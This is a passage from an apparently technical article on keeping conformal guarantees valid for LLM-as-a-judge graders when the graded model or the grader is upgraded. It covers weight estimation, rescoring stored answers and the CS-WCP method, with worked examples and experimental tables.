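| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.046 | −0.089 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 | 0.64 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.38 | 0.09 | −0.127 | −0.330 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.18 | −0.115 | −0.218 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the corrected estimates put it far behind. Their 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion would have looked well supported. The raw verdicts already put Gemma 3 behind, and the correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. Even in mathematics, where the difference in $J$ could have been due to chance, the correction made a near tie look like a clear loss for Gemma 3.

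The size of the error follows from the pass-rate formula. If a team uses sensitivity and specificity from the earlier model, the estimate for the new one is off by

$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta\text{se}-(1-\theta)\,\Delta\text{sp}}{J_{\text{earlier}}},$$

where $\theta$ is the new model's true accuracy and $\Delta$ means the new model's value minus the earlier one's. In biology, Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. That gap and a small one in specificity give an error of −0.46. The actual estimate of Gemma 3's accuracy was 0.24 instead of 0.77, so the formula explains most of the error.

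Collecting labels for both models helped, but not enough. The Rogan-Gladen correction with separate labels for each model gave intervals for biology that were more than 0.9 wide. PPI++, an estimator that combines each model's own labels with the grader's verdicts, estimated the sign of the difference correctly but overstated its size by a factor of about three.

The experiment compares two families of models, so it may overstate the change between successive versions from one developer. The labels also fit the graders' task poorly, because a model can reach the right option through bad reasoning, and a grader that rejects the reasoning is then counted as wrong. Both graders passed 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, which suggests that the rejections had a common cause in the answers themselves. The answers may have contained too little reasoning to judge once the final choice was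 removed.

Fiedler reused Qwen's labels without weights, so the study doesn't show whether weighting would have helped. If thin reasoning was the cause, weighting on reasoning length might have helped. The published figures allow a rough check of the crudest option, weighting on the verdict alone. With Mistral Large in biology, about 19% of Qwen's passed answers were wrong, compared with 21% of Gemma 3's. Applying Qwen's share to Gemma 3's pass rate predicts a false-pass rate of 14%, and the actual rate was about 15%. The prediction is within 2.5 percentage points of the actual rate for all four combinations in the table, but too low in three.

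The same weighting would have done badly on accuracy. About 7% of Qwen's failed biology answers were correct, compared with 70% of Gemma 3's. This change is a problem for a team that wants to compare the models or send fewer good answers to reviewers, but not for one that only needs to limit false passes, because failed answers don't affect the false-pass rate.

### Why some assumption about the labels is unavoidable

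*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) proves that no method can produce useful prediction sets without some assumption about how people would label the successor's answers. If a method guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ however people would label those answers, its sets must contain on average at least $2(1-\alpha)$ of the two labels, "pass" and "fail". For 90% coverage, that is 1.8 labels out of a possible 2.

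The proof compares a situation in which people would accept every answer the successor gives with one in which they would reject every answer. The old labels, the successor's answers and the grader's scores are the same in both, so the method produces the same sets, or the same distribution of sets if it is randomized. To reach 90% coverage, its sets must contain "pass" at least 90% of the time in the first situation and "fail" at least 90% of the time in the second. The average number of labels in a set is the sum of these two probabilities, so it is at least 1.8.

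A method that ignores all the data can do equally well by giving both labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. This has 90% coverage and an average of exactly 1.8 labels. On a five-point scale, the same argument with five situations gives an average of at least 4.5 labels.

Error rates have a similar limit. If people would reject every one of the successor's answers, then every pass is a false pass, so a grader with a guaranteed false-pass rate of 10% could pass at most 10% of the answers. This limit would apply even if the answers were excellent, because no one can tell the two cases apart without labels.

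Nobody expects people to reject everything a new model writes, and ruling out such extremes makes useful sets possible. One way is to limit the average change in the labels. Let

$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_1}\Big[\text{TV}\big(p_1(y\mid x),\,p_0(y\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where TV is the total variation distance. If the weights are exact, coverage is at least $1-\alpha-\kappa$. In the example with scores of 0.9, the chance of acceptance fell by 10 percentage points for 80% of the successor's answers. If nothing changed for the rest, $\kappa$ is 8 points, and so is the gap between the 4% estimate and the true false-pass rate of 12%.

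A team willing to assume $\kappa\le5\%$ could run the weighted method at 95% to guarantee 90%. But the two-situation argument also shows that unlabelled answers can't confirm an upper limit on $\kappa$, so the 5% has to come from knowledge of how the developers built the successor or from a few new human labels.

### When the grader changes too

Teams also replace their graders. A threshold set on the old grader's scores may then have no useful meaning for the new grader's scores, even if the graded model hasn't changed.

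Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three pairs of successive graders on 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. They kept the proposals fixed, so only the grader differed within each pair. They preregistered their analysis and measured shifts in standard deviations of the scores.

Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.3 on a set of 48 reference proposals, but by only 0.1 on a larger set, where the difference could have been chance. Newer graders are therefore not always stricter, though three upgrades are too few to establish what usually happens.

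Mistral-Small 3.2 had a more serious problem, giving 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and it could list defects when asked for them instead of a score. On code reviews, its scores separated good from bad normally. A team that only read the comments, or only tested the grader on code, would have missed the failure.

The order of the scores changed in all three pairs, and between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different after the upgrade. Random variation within a single version accounts for some of this, because the graders ran at a temperature of 0.6. For the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the new version separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than the old one, so a changed order can be an improvement. No formula that converts old scores into new ones can reproduce the new order, because two proposals with the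 same old score can have different new scores.

Scores can also change when the grader's weights stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) ran eight small language models on multiple-choice and classification questions, varying only the temperature and numerical precision. The target coverage was 90%. For MMLU-Pro, they fixed the deployed settings at a low temperature and 4-bit precision. Average coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same settings. When calibration used the other eleven settings, coverage averaged 63.9%, and it was 50.8% for the worst of them.

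Temperature affects coverage because it changes the model's probabilities, and the nonconformity score in these experiments is one minus the probability of the correct label. Suppose there are only two labels, and the model gives the wrong one a raw score 2 units higher than the correct one. At a temperature of 2, the correct label has a probability of 27% and a nonconformity score of 0.73. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability is 2% and its nonconformity score is 0.98. A threshold of 0.8, calibrated at a temperature of 2, would include the correct label at that temperature but exclude it at 0.5.

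Coverage fell less on other datasets, averaging 82.7% on CommonsenseQA and 86.3% on DBPedia with mismatched settings, and some models had more coverage than intended. None of the models in the study were graders. But a grader that outputs a probability for each rating works the same way, so the risk applies to methods like conformalized quantile regression on a grader's logits. Temperature doesn't affect a grader that outputs only its most probable verdict, although lower precision can still change the verdict.

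### Rescoring the stored answers

Unlike a change in how people would label the successor's answers, a changed grader needs no new labels. The human labels describe the answers, so they stay valid whichever grader reads them. The repair is as follows:

1. Fix everything about the new grader: its version, prompt, temperature, precision, and the number of calls per answer.
2. Run it on the stored calibration answers and compute new nonconformity scores or losses from the old human labels.
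3. If the graded model has changed too, run the new grader on the successor's unlabelled answers. Recompute the weights if they depend on the grader's result.
4. Find the threshold or pass mark as before.

After rescoring, every calibration score comes from the same function as the scores in deployment. If the graded model hasn't changed, this restores exchangeability, so the ordinary guarantee holds. If the model has changed, the weighted guarantee applies under its usual assumptions. Rescoring 200 labeled answers takes 200 runs of the grader, but the team must have kept the full prompts and answers, not just the old scores.

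In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) tested the same idea on language models that classify text or answer multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned each model on one task after another and kept using the threshold from before the updates. In the worst case, coverage fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its starting value. In a mixed sequence of tasks, coverage fell by 33 points with the old thresholds. Recomputing the scores on 200 stored cases per task reduced the drop to 1.8 points. A team that watches only its new grader's accuracy could therefore miss a large drop in coverage.

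Like the old grader, the new one must not have learned from the calibration labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a grader whose prompt was tuned on 15 directories of code agreed with the human labels on those directories 80% of the time, but only 51.9% on the full suite of 54 repositories. The full suite may have been harder, which could explain part of the gap. Choosing between the old and new graders by comparing them on the calibration set also uses the labels. If the guarantee is a high-probability one, the team can allow for this choice by giving each grader half of the permitted failure probability.

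If a hosting service may change the settings without notice, the team can rescore the answers under each plausible setting and use the largest threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that this restored coverage in nearly all their tests but made the prediction sets larger.

Rescoring makes the guarantee valid but doesn't make a bad grader useful. If the new grader gives 93% of answers the same score and people reject a quarter of those answers, passing that score would produce a false-pass rate of about 23%. To meet a 10% limit, the pass mark would have to be above that score, so at least 93% of answers would fail. Zhang and Yang recommend withholding such a grader and propose testing each new version first, with about 200 grader calls on a set of reference cases. The team can use the stored calibration answers for this test, provided it doesn't then tune the grader on the results.

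## What is lost when the weights are estimated

The guarantees for coverage and false passes assume that the team knows the exact weights, such as 0.625 for short answers and 2.5 for long ones. In practice, the team has to estimate the weights from a sample of each model's answers. Errors in these estimates can push coverage below the target, even if the grader stays the same and its scores mean the same thing for both models.

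### A bound on the lost coverage

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, proved a bound on this loss. Write $\hat w(x)$ for the estimated weights, and scale them so that they average 1 over the earlier model's answers, as the true weights do. (Scaling doesn't change the threshold.) If the team fits them on answers outside the calibration set, then

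$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_0\big|\hat w(X)-w(X)\big| ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is an average over the earlier model's answers. Coverage therefore falls by at most half the mean absolute weight error.

The proof treats the estimated weights as the exact weights for a hypothetical successor whose answers have distribution $\tilde p_1(x)=\hat w(x)\,p_0(x)$. This is a probability distribution because the estimated weights average 1 under $p_0$. If the new answer came from $\tilde p_1$ and people labelled it by the usual rule, $\hat w$ would be the true likelihood ratio, and the weighted theorem would give coverage of at least $1-\alpha$.

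The real new answer comes from $p_1$ instead. Given the calibration set and the estimated weights, the method assigns a definite prediction set to every possible answer. The chance that the set contains the human label then depends only on the distribution of the new answer. Replacing $\tilde p_1$ with $p_1$ can change that chance by at most the total variation distance between them. The labelling rule is the same under both, so it adds nothing to the distance, which is

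$$\text{TV}(p_1,\tilde p_1)=\tfrac12\int|p_1(x)-\tilde p_1(x)|\,dx=\tfrac12\int|w(x)-\hat w(x)|\,p_0(x)\,dx=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_0|\hat w(X)-w(X)| .$$

Estimating the weights can weaken the guarantee by at most the distance between the successor's actual distribution and the one that the estimated weights imply. The argument also works for conformal risk control. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most $\alpha$ plus this distance.

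The team has to fit the weights on answers outside the calibration set because the proof treats $\hat w$ as fixed before the calibration answers are drawn. These separate answers don't need human labels, so a team that can still run the earlier model can generate as many as it needs. If the developer has withdrawn that model, the team is limited to the answers it stored.

Lei and Candès also give an upper bound on coverage, which the weighted method lacks in general. If no scores are tied and the weights stay below a fixed maximum, coverage exceeds $1-\alpha$ by at most the same weight error plus a term proportional to $1/n$.

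### The wrong weights for long answers

Suppose half of the successor's answers are long, as before, but the team estimates that share at 40%. The team's weights are then $0.6/0.8=0.75$ for short answers and $0.4/0.2=2$ for long ones.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the earlier model's answers | 80% | 20% |
| True weight | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Estimated weight | 0.75 | 2 |
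| Absolute error | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The mean absolute error is $0.8\times0.125+0.2\times0.5=0.2$, so guaranteed coverage falls by half that, or 10 percentage points. The total variation distance gives the same figure, because the estimated weights imply 40% long answers and the true share is 50%. A team aiming for 90% coverage could be sure of only 80%.

The false-pass rate is off by much less than this. The estimated weights give $0.6\times5\%+0.4\times20\%=11\%$, while the true rate is 12.5%. The team has moved 10% of the answers from a group with a 20% error rate to one with a 5% rate, which lowers the estimate by $0.1\times(20\%-5\%)=1.5\%$. In general, the loss is at most the total variation distance times the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among the kinds of answer. The bound of Lei and Candès is the worst case, in which the grader is always wrong on long answers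 and never wrong on short ones.

The direction of the error also matters. If the team had estimated the long share at 60%, its false-pass rate would have been 14%, and its pass mark would only have been stricter than necessary. The bound is the same in both directions because it uses no information about the labels.

Wrong weights can also have a higher effective sample size than the right ones. Here it is $200^2/250=160$ instead of 128.

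Sampling error alone is unlikely to put the share of long answers off by 10 points. If the team knows the earlier model's mix and counts long answers in a random sample of 1,000 from the successor, the standard error of the share is 1.6 points. With an error of 10 points, the sample was more likely unrepresentative, for example because the team ran the successor on test prompts that call for shorter answers than users' prompts do.

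### Why the team can't compute its own loss

The team can't compute the bound because it depends on the true weights, which the team doesn't know. It can at best look for signs that its estimates are wrong. For example, it can draw old answers in proportion to their estimated weights, mix them with an equal number of the successor's answers, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The highest accuracy any classifier can reach is $\tfrac12(1+\text{TV})$. In the example this is 55%, which the rule "long answers come from the successor" achieves.

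If the classifier's accuracy on held-out answers is reliably above 50%, this therefore proves that the weights are wrong and gives a lower bound on their error. An accuracy of 50% is only weak evidence that the weights are right, because a better classifier might have found a difference.

Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) proved in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* that this problem has no general solution. If a method guarantees finite-sample coverage under every covariate shift, without knowing in advance either the weights or the distribution of the label given the case, then its prediction sets for continuous labels must be infinitely large with high probability. Unlike the earlier impossibility result from Shihab and Afrin, which concerned changes in how people label, this one applies even when the labelling rule stays the same.

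A detailed description of the answers allows more possible shifts than a finite sample can rule out. For example, all of the successor's answers might share a subtle property that the labelled answers almost never have. The weights are much easier to estimate when the description has only a few groups, because the team can count the answers in each group and put an interval around its weight.

### A classifier that tells the two models' answers apart

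When the description has too many values to count, the most common approach is to train a classifier. Its inputs are descriptions of unlabelled answers from both models, and its output is the probability $\eta(x)$ that an answer with description $x$ came from the successor. By Bayes' rule, the weight is

$$\hat w(x)=\frac{n_0}{n_1}\cdot\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)} ,$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of answers from the earlier model and the successor in the training data. With 1,000 answers from each, the long ones would be 200 from the earlier model and 500 from the successor. The right probability for a long answer is $500/700=71.4\%$, which gives a weight of 2.5.

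Dividing by $1-\eta$ makes the weights sensitive to small errors in $\eta$ when $\eta$ is near 1. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026, preprint) includes a short proof of this. Suppose the true probability is 99%, so the weight is 99. A classifier that reports 99.99% is off by less than one percentage point, but its weight is 9,999. If one of 200 calibration labels had that weight and the others had weights near 1, it would hold 98% of the total weight.

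The most accurate classifier isn't necessarily the best one for estimating the weights. If the successor always opens with a heading and the earlier model never did, a good classifier will separate their outputs perfectly, and the weights will be zero or infinite even if headings have nothing to do with the grader's errors. But a weak classifier gives a probability of about 50% for every output, so the weights stay near 1 and correct almost none of the shift.

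Classifier weights can work well when the shift is mild. They did in the airfoil experiment of Tibshirani and colleagues, and in Lei and Candès's tests on simulated medical data. Lei and Candès predicted how each person would respond to a treatment, using only the people who had received it. The treated people correspond to the earlier model's answers, and a classifier estimates each person's chance of having been treated.

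The simulations used eight scenarios that differed in the number of features (10 or 100), the noise, and the correlation between features. Each scenario had 100 datasets of 1,000 people, of whom about 417 were treated. Three quarters of the data went to fitting, which left roughly 100 treated people for calibration. Weighted conformal prediction had almost exactly the target coverage of 95% in all eight scenarios. BART, a Bayesian method based on decision trees, fell below the target when the noise varied between people.

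The chance of treatment ranged only from 25% to 50%, though, so no weight was more than twice another. When the weights depend on answer length alone, the largest is already four times the smallest.

### Matching averages without a ratio

Kernel mean matching avoids the division by choosing the weights directly, so that the weighted average description of the calibration answers matches the average description of the successor's answers. In the length example, the description could be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Matching then puts half of the total weight on the 40 long answers, or 2.5 on each if the weights are equal within each group.

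With richer descriptions, matching a few averages isn't enough, because two distributions can have the same averages and still be very different. The method therefore uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two descriptions are. The kernel implicitly gives each answer a very long list of features $\varphi(x)$. For calibration answers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and successor answers $z_1,\dots,z_m$, the method solves

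$$\min_{w}\ \Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\varphi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\varphi(z_j)\Big\|^2\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le w_i\le B,\quad \Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i-1\Big|\le\epsilon .$$

The cap $B$ keeps any one label from dominating. The output is a list of $n$ weights, with no formula for weighting a new answer. Laghuvarapu and colleagues therefore leave the new answer's weight out when they compute the threshold. Every answer then gets the same threshold, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

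They prove a different one. Given the descriptions, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration labels, coverage differs from the target by at most

$$c\cdot\text{MMD}+2\varepsilon+\Big(5+\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(1/\delta)}\Big)\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}} .$$

Here MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far the weighted old answers still are from the successor's distribution. The constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ depend on how smoothly the distribution of nonconformity scores varies with the description, which the team doesn't know. The method both matches averages and caps the weights because a better match reduces the formula's first term and more even weights reduce its last.

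The bound is too loose to certify a threshold with a few hundred labels. With an effective sample size of 128 and $\delta=5\%$, the last term alone is 55 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would require an effective sample size of about 15,500.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested the method on five datasets in which a neural network predicts a property of a molecule, such as toxicity. For each dataset, they took the 15% of molecules farthest from the average molecule as the test set, and calibrated on molecules from the rest. They described each molecule by 64 numbers from inside the network. They also tried a selective version, which makes predictions only for the half of the test molecules that best match the calibration molecules. The table gives the average gap between actual and target coverage, in percentage points, over nine targets from 50% to 90%.

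| Dataset (calibration molecules) | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Matching, selected half only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES, mutations (1,092) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21, toxicity (1,090) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins, entry to the brain (305) | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG, heart toxicity (2,017) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV, activity against the virus (6,169) | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

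Kernel mean matching did better than classifier weights on four of the five datasets. On the HIV data, classifier weights did worse than no weights, even with over 6,000 calibration molecules.

The selective version produced the headline result, a gap 55% smaller than that of the group's earlier method. Without the selection, the reduction is about 19%. The comparison also favours the selective version because it skips the hardest half of the molecules. A grader that did the same would send about half of the successor's answers to people, which is a reasonable way to handle unfamiliar answers but is expensive.

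On BBB-Martins, the gap is above 20 points with every method. It is hard to tell whether the weights were poor or the property depends on structure differently in unusual molecules. The second case would be a conditional shift, which these weights can't correct.

### Fitting weights under a cap

A third approach fits the weight function by least squares. The team would like to minimise the mean squared error $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_0(\hat w-w)^2$, but doesn't know $w$. Expanding the square helps, because $\mathbb{E}_0[\hat w\,w]=\mathbb{E}_1[\hat w]$, the average estimated weight over the successor's answers. Apart from a constant, the error is therefore

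$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_0\big[\hat w(X)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_1\big[\hat w(X)\big] ,$$

and the team can estimate both terms from unlabelled answers. If there are only a few groups, the minimum for each group is its share of the successor's answers divided by its share of the earlier model's.

Rare groups can make this fit fail badly. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 5% of the successor's output but only 0.1% of the earlier model's, so its true weight is 50 and all other answers have a weight of about 0.95. A random sample of 500 old answers has a 61% chance of containing none of the rare kind. When that happens, the first term, which penalises large weights, doesn't apply to the rare kind. If the weights must also average 1, the best fit gives the rare kind a weight of 1,000 and all other answers a weight of 0. The permitted loss of coverage is then 95 percentage points.

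The preprint *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) analyses examples of this type and proposes fitting the weights under a cap $B$. Many people already cap weights after fitting them, but that doesn't help here. With a cap of 5, the weights of 1,000 and 0 become 5 and 0, and the rare kind still has all the weight. If the cap applies during the fit, raising the weight of the rare kind above 5 no longer improves the fit, and the other answers get the correct weight, about 0.95.

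Capping introduces a bias, because some true weights are larger than the cap. Wang and Goel measure it by the weight that the cap removes,

$$\Delta_B=\mathbb{E}_0\big[\max(w(X)-B,\,0)\big]=1-\mathbb{E}_0\big[\min(w(X),B)\big] .$$

With perfectly fitted capped weights, coverage falls by at most $\Delta_B$. The factor of one half is missing because capped weights average less than 1. The team can use the second expression to estimate the bias. Since the true weights average 1, the team averages its capped weights over some of the earlier model's answers and subtracts the result from 1. In the rare-kind example, this gives about 5%.

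To correct for the bias, the team runs the weighted method at a higher level, $1-\alpha+\hat\Delta_B+3\epsilon$, where $\hat\Delta_B$ is the estimated bias and $\epsilon$ bounds the mean absolute error of the fit below the cap. Without the $\epsilon$ term, a 90% target becomes 95% in the rare-kind example. The target rises by 5 points because the method has almost no information about 5% of the successor's answers and has to allow for errors on all of them.

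The correction limits how low the cap can go. For the short and long answers, a cap of 2.4 removes $0.2\times0.1=2\%$ of the weight, which raises the level from 90% to 92%. A cap of 2 removes 10%, which raises the level to 100%, so every prediction set contains every label. A level of 100% is more cautious than necessary, because the capped weights, scaled to average 1, imply 44% long answers instead of 50%, and the true loss of coverage is therefore at most 5.6 points.

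Clipping is most useful when a few answers have huge weights but account for little of the successor's output. In one of Wang and Goel's examples, the weights have no upper limit and their average square is infinite, yet a cap of 10 removes only 2.5% of the weight. Leaving the data unweighted in the same example could lower coverage by up to 25 percentage points.

The estimated bias doesn't detect errors that cancel. The mistaken weights of 0.75 and 2 average 1, so the estimated bias is zero even though the permitted loss is 10 points. Only $\epsilon$ covers such errors, and the team has to get its value from theory. If the constants in the proof are taken literally, reaching an $\epsilon$ of 2 points with a cap of 2.5 and 95% confidence takes about five trillion unlabelled answers from the earlier model, so in practice a team would have to guess $\epsilon$. The proof does establish that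 the number of answers needed doesn't depend on how large the uncapped weights are. The theorem also doesn't cover errors that arise because the chosen family of weight functions can't represent the true weights.

Wang and Goel's main experiment used iWildCam, a set of about 203,000 wildlife-camera photographs to be classified by species. In each of 30 trials, they calibrated on photographs from 20 camera locations and tested on 20 others, with a target coverage of 80%. Unweighted conformal prediction fell well short of the target. Coverage averaged close to 80% with both ordinary and capped weights, and it varied least from trial to trial with capped weights. But with caps of 40 and 80, coverage was well below the target.

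Wang and Goel got a different result in a smaller experiment on crime rates in 1,994 US communities. They calibrated on communities where a given racial group's share of the population was at or below the median, and tested on the rest. When that group was Black residents, low caps led to large shortfalls in coverage, while high caps and uncapped weights did not. A team therefore can't assume that a lower cap is safer. Wang and Goel suspect that their family of weight functions didn't fit this shift. They suggest choosing the cap by adding to the fitting error a penalty that grows with the cap. This worked in a simulation, but the team still has to choose the size of the penalty.

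### When a good model of the label makes up for poor weights

Errors in the weights matter only if the grader's error rate differs between kinds of answer. If the grader had wrongly passed 10% of short answers and 10% of long ones, every set of weights would have given the right false-pass rate. So a team can also protect its coverage by modelling the human label well enough to even out these differences. Statisticians call a method doubly robust if it works when either of two estimated components is accurate, in this case the weights or the label model.

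Lei and Candès show that weighted conformalized quantile regression can keep coverage about right even when the weights are poor. Suppose the range that the method fits, before it applies the threshold, already contains 90% of the human ratings for every kind of answer. Then 90% of the nonconformity scores are at or below zero among both short and long answers. Weighting the two groups differently leaves that share at 90%, so the threshold comes out near zero and coverage is about 90%.

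This holds only in the limit of large samples. In the most favourable case they consider, the shortfall in coverage is at most an unspecified constant times

$$\Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{1/3}+\text{the largest error in the fitted range} .$$

The first term is 0.30 for 200 labels and still 0.10 for 10,000. The theorem also assumes that the label varies continuously near the ends of the range, which isn't true of ratings from 1 to 5 or of pass/fail labels. The label model also has to be accurate for the successor's answers, including kinds that are rare among the old labels.

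Yang and colleagues build double robustness into the calculation of the threshold itself. For the false-pass rate, the idea comes to this. Let $\hat m(x)$ be a model's prediction of the chance that an answer with description $x$ is a false pass. The team averages these predictions over the successor's $m$ unlabelled answers, then uses the weighted old labels to correct the model's errors:

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \hat m(z_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat w(x_i)\big(L_i-\hat m(x_i)\big) ,$$

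where $L_i$ is 1 if calibration answer $i$ is a false pass and 0 otherwise. If $m(x)$ is the true chance of a false pass, the expected error of this estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_0\big[(\hat w(X)-w(X))\,(m(X)-\hat m(X))\big] .$$

The two errors multiply, so the result is accurate if either one is small.

Suppose the team has a representative sample of the successor's answers, half of them long, but a poorly fitted classifier gives weights of 0.75 for short answers and 2 for long ones. The label model predicts false-pass rates of 6% for short answers and 16% for long ones, when the true rates are 5% and 20%. The average prediction is $0.5\times6\%+0.5\times16\%=11\%$. The correction is $0.8\times0.75\times(5\%-6\%)+0.2\times2\times(20\%-16\%)=1\%$. Adding it gives 12%, which is closer to the true 12.5% than the 11% that either the weights or the label model would give alone.

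The example leaves out sampling noise. With only 200 labels, some of which must be used to fit the label model, that noise can easily be larger than these gains. Yang and colleagues accordingly prove coverage only in large samples.

Double robustness also doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample. If the 40% estimate came from test prompts that call for shorter answers, the average prediction would use the wrong mix too. It doesn't help with conditional shift either, because the label model is trained on the earlier model's labels.

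## Building uncertainty about the weights into the guarantee

Suppose a team counts 40 long answers in a random sample of 100 from the successor. The estimated share of long answers is 40%, with an exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval of 30% to 50%. If the false-pass rate is 5% on short answers and 20% on long ones, the overall rate is 9.5% when 30% of answers are long and 12.5% when 50% are. A cautious team would choose its pass mark as if 50% were long. With 400 long answers in a sample of 1,000, the interval would narrow to 37% to 43%, and the overall false-pass rate would be between 10.5% and 11.5%.

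Unlike the weight-error bound from Lei and Candès, such an interval depends only on counts, and the team chooses how often it may be wrong. But it covers only sampling error, so it doesn't help if the 100 answers came from unrepresentative prompts.

### Every set of weights that fits the counts

CS-WCP, the method that Shihab and Afrin propose, applies this idea to prediction sets:

1. Divide the answers into $G$ groups before looking at any labels.
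2. Count the groups in two unlabelled samples, one from each model, that don't overlap with the calibration set.
3. Put an exact interval around each of the $2G$ shares, wide enough that all of them are right together with probability at least $1-\delta_w$.
4. Find each group's smallest possible weight by dividing the lower end of its successor share by the upper end of its earlier share. Find the largest by dividing the upper end by the lower end.
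5. For each new answer, keep every label that weighted conformal prediction would keep under at least one combination of weights in these ranges.

Suppose the team also counts 20 long answers in 100 from the earlier model. With only two groups, the interval for short answers follows from the one for long answers, so two 97.5% intervals, one for each model, give 95% confidence overall. The interval for the share of long answers is 29% to 52% for the successor and 12% to 31% for the earlier model. The weight of a long answer could then be anywhere from 0.95 to 4.4, and the weight of a short one from 0.55 to 1.02. The true weights are 2.5 and 0.625.

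The team doesn't have to try every combination. For a candidate label, let $a_g$ be the number of cases in group $g$ that score at least as high as the candidate, and $b_g$ the number of all cases in the group. Both counts include the new answer. Weighted conformal prediction keeps the label when

$$\sum_g w_g\,(a_g-\alpha b_g)>0 .$$

Each group's weight appears in only one term, so the sum is largest when every group with a positive bracket has its largest weight and every other group has its smallest. The team has to check only that combination.

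For example, suppose the target is 90%, the new answer is long, and 4 of the 160 short labels and 5 of the 40 long ones score at least as high as the candidate. The bracket is $4-16=-12$ for short answers and $6-4.1=1.9$ for long ones. The estimated weights of 0.75 and 2 give a sum of −5.2, and the true weights give −2.75, so either pair would drop the label. The extreme weights of 0.55 and 4.4 give a positive sum, so CS-WCP keeps the label, and allowing for uncertainty in this way makes the sets larger.

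Shihab and Afrin prove that coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\delta_w-\tau-\kappa .$$

The penalty $\delta_w$ is the chance that at least one interval is wrong. When all of them are right, the true group weights are among the combinations, so the final set contains everything in the set built from the exact weights.

The penalty $\tau$ covers changes within groups. Reweighting makes long answers as common as they are for the successor, but they are still the earlier model's answers and might contain less code than the successor's. $\tau$ is the total variation distance between the successor's distribution of cases and the earlier model's reweighted distribution. The last penalty, $\kappa$, is the average change in how people label the same described case, as before.

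The team controls only $\delta_w$. With $\alpha=10\%$ and $\delta_w=5\%$, the guarantee is 85% even if the groups capture the shift perfectly. A team that wants 90% has to set $\alpha$ to 5%. More unlabelled answers narrow the weight ranges but don't reduce $\tau$ or $\kappa$.

### Two sets of 336 transfers

Shihab and Afrin tested CS-WCP with eight open graders of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. The label was whether an answer was correct, so each prediction set contained one label or both. In each "transfer", they calibrated on one population of answers and tested on another, with a 90% target.

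The first 336 transfers used constructed mixtures. In 288 of them, the answers came from three small language models. One population took 60% of its answers from one model and 20% from each of the others, and the second population favoured a different model. The other 48 transfers mixed accurate summaries with summaries that contained planted errors. The groups were the sources of the answers, so $\tau$ and $\kappa$ were zero by design, and no weight exceeded 3. These transfers resemble a change of graded model but are much easier, because a real successor isn't a new mixture of models that the team already has labels for.

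The other 336 were natural transfers between seven tasks, such as from mathematics problems to reading comprehension. An algorithm formed three groups of similar texts, but nothing ensured that the groups captured the differences between tasks.

A transfer counts as a failure in the table if its observed coverage was below 90%. Most transfers had 140 or 150 test cases, so some failures are due to chance.

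| Method and target | Constructed: coverage | Failures | Average set size | Natural: coverage | Failures | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights, 90% | 95.4% | 44 | 1.65 | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 |
| No weights, 92.5% | 97.1% | 16 | 1.74 | 89.8% | 110 | 1.65 |
| No weights, 98% | 99.1% | 1 | 1.86 | 97.1% | 31 | 1.88 |
| Estimated group weights, 90% | 96.4% | 28 | 1.70 | 95.1% | 59 | 1.84 |
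| Estimated group weights, 92.5% | 97.5% | 8 | 1.76 | 97.0% | 38 | 1.89 |
| CS-WCP, 90% | 97.3% | 13 | 1.74 | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 |

At the same target, CS-WCP had far fewer failures than unweighted conformal prediction in both sets of transfers. But the unweighted method, which ignores the shift, did about as well when given a higher target. On the constructed transfers, it had 16 failures with a 92.5% target and the same average set size as CS-WCP. On the natural transfers, it had fewer failures than CS-WCP with a 98% target and almost the same average set size.

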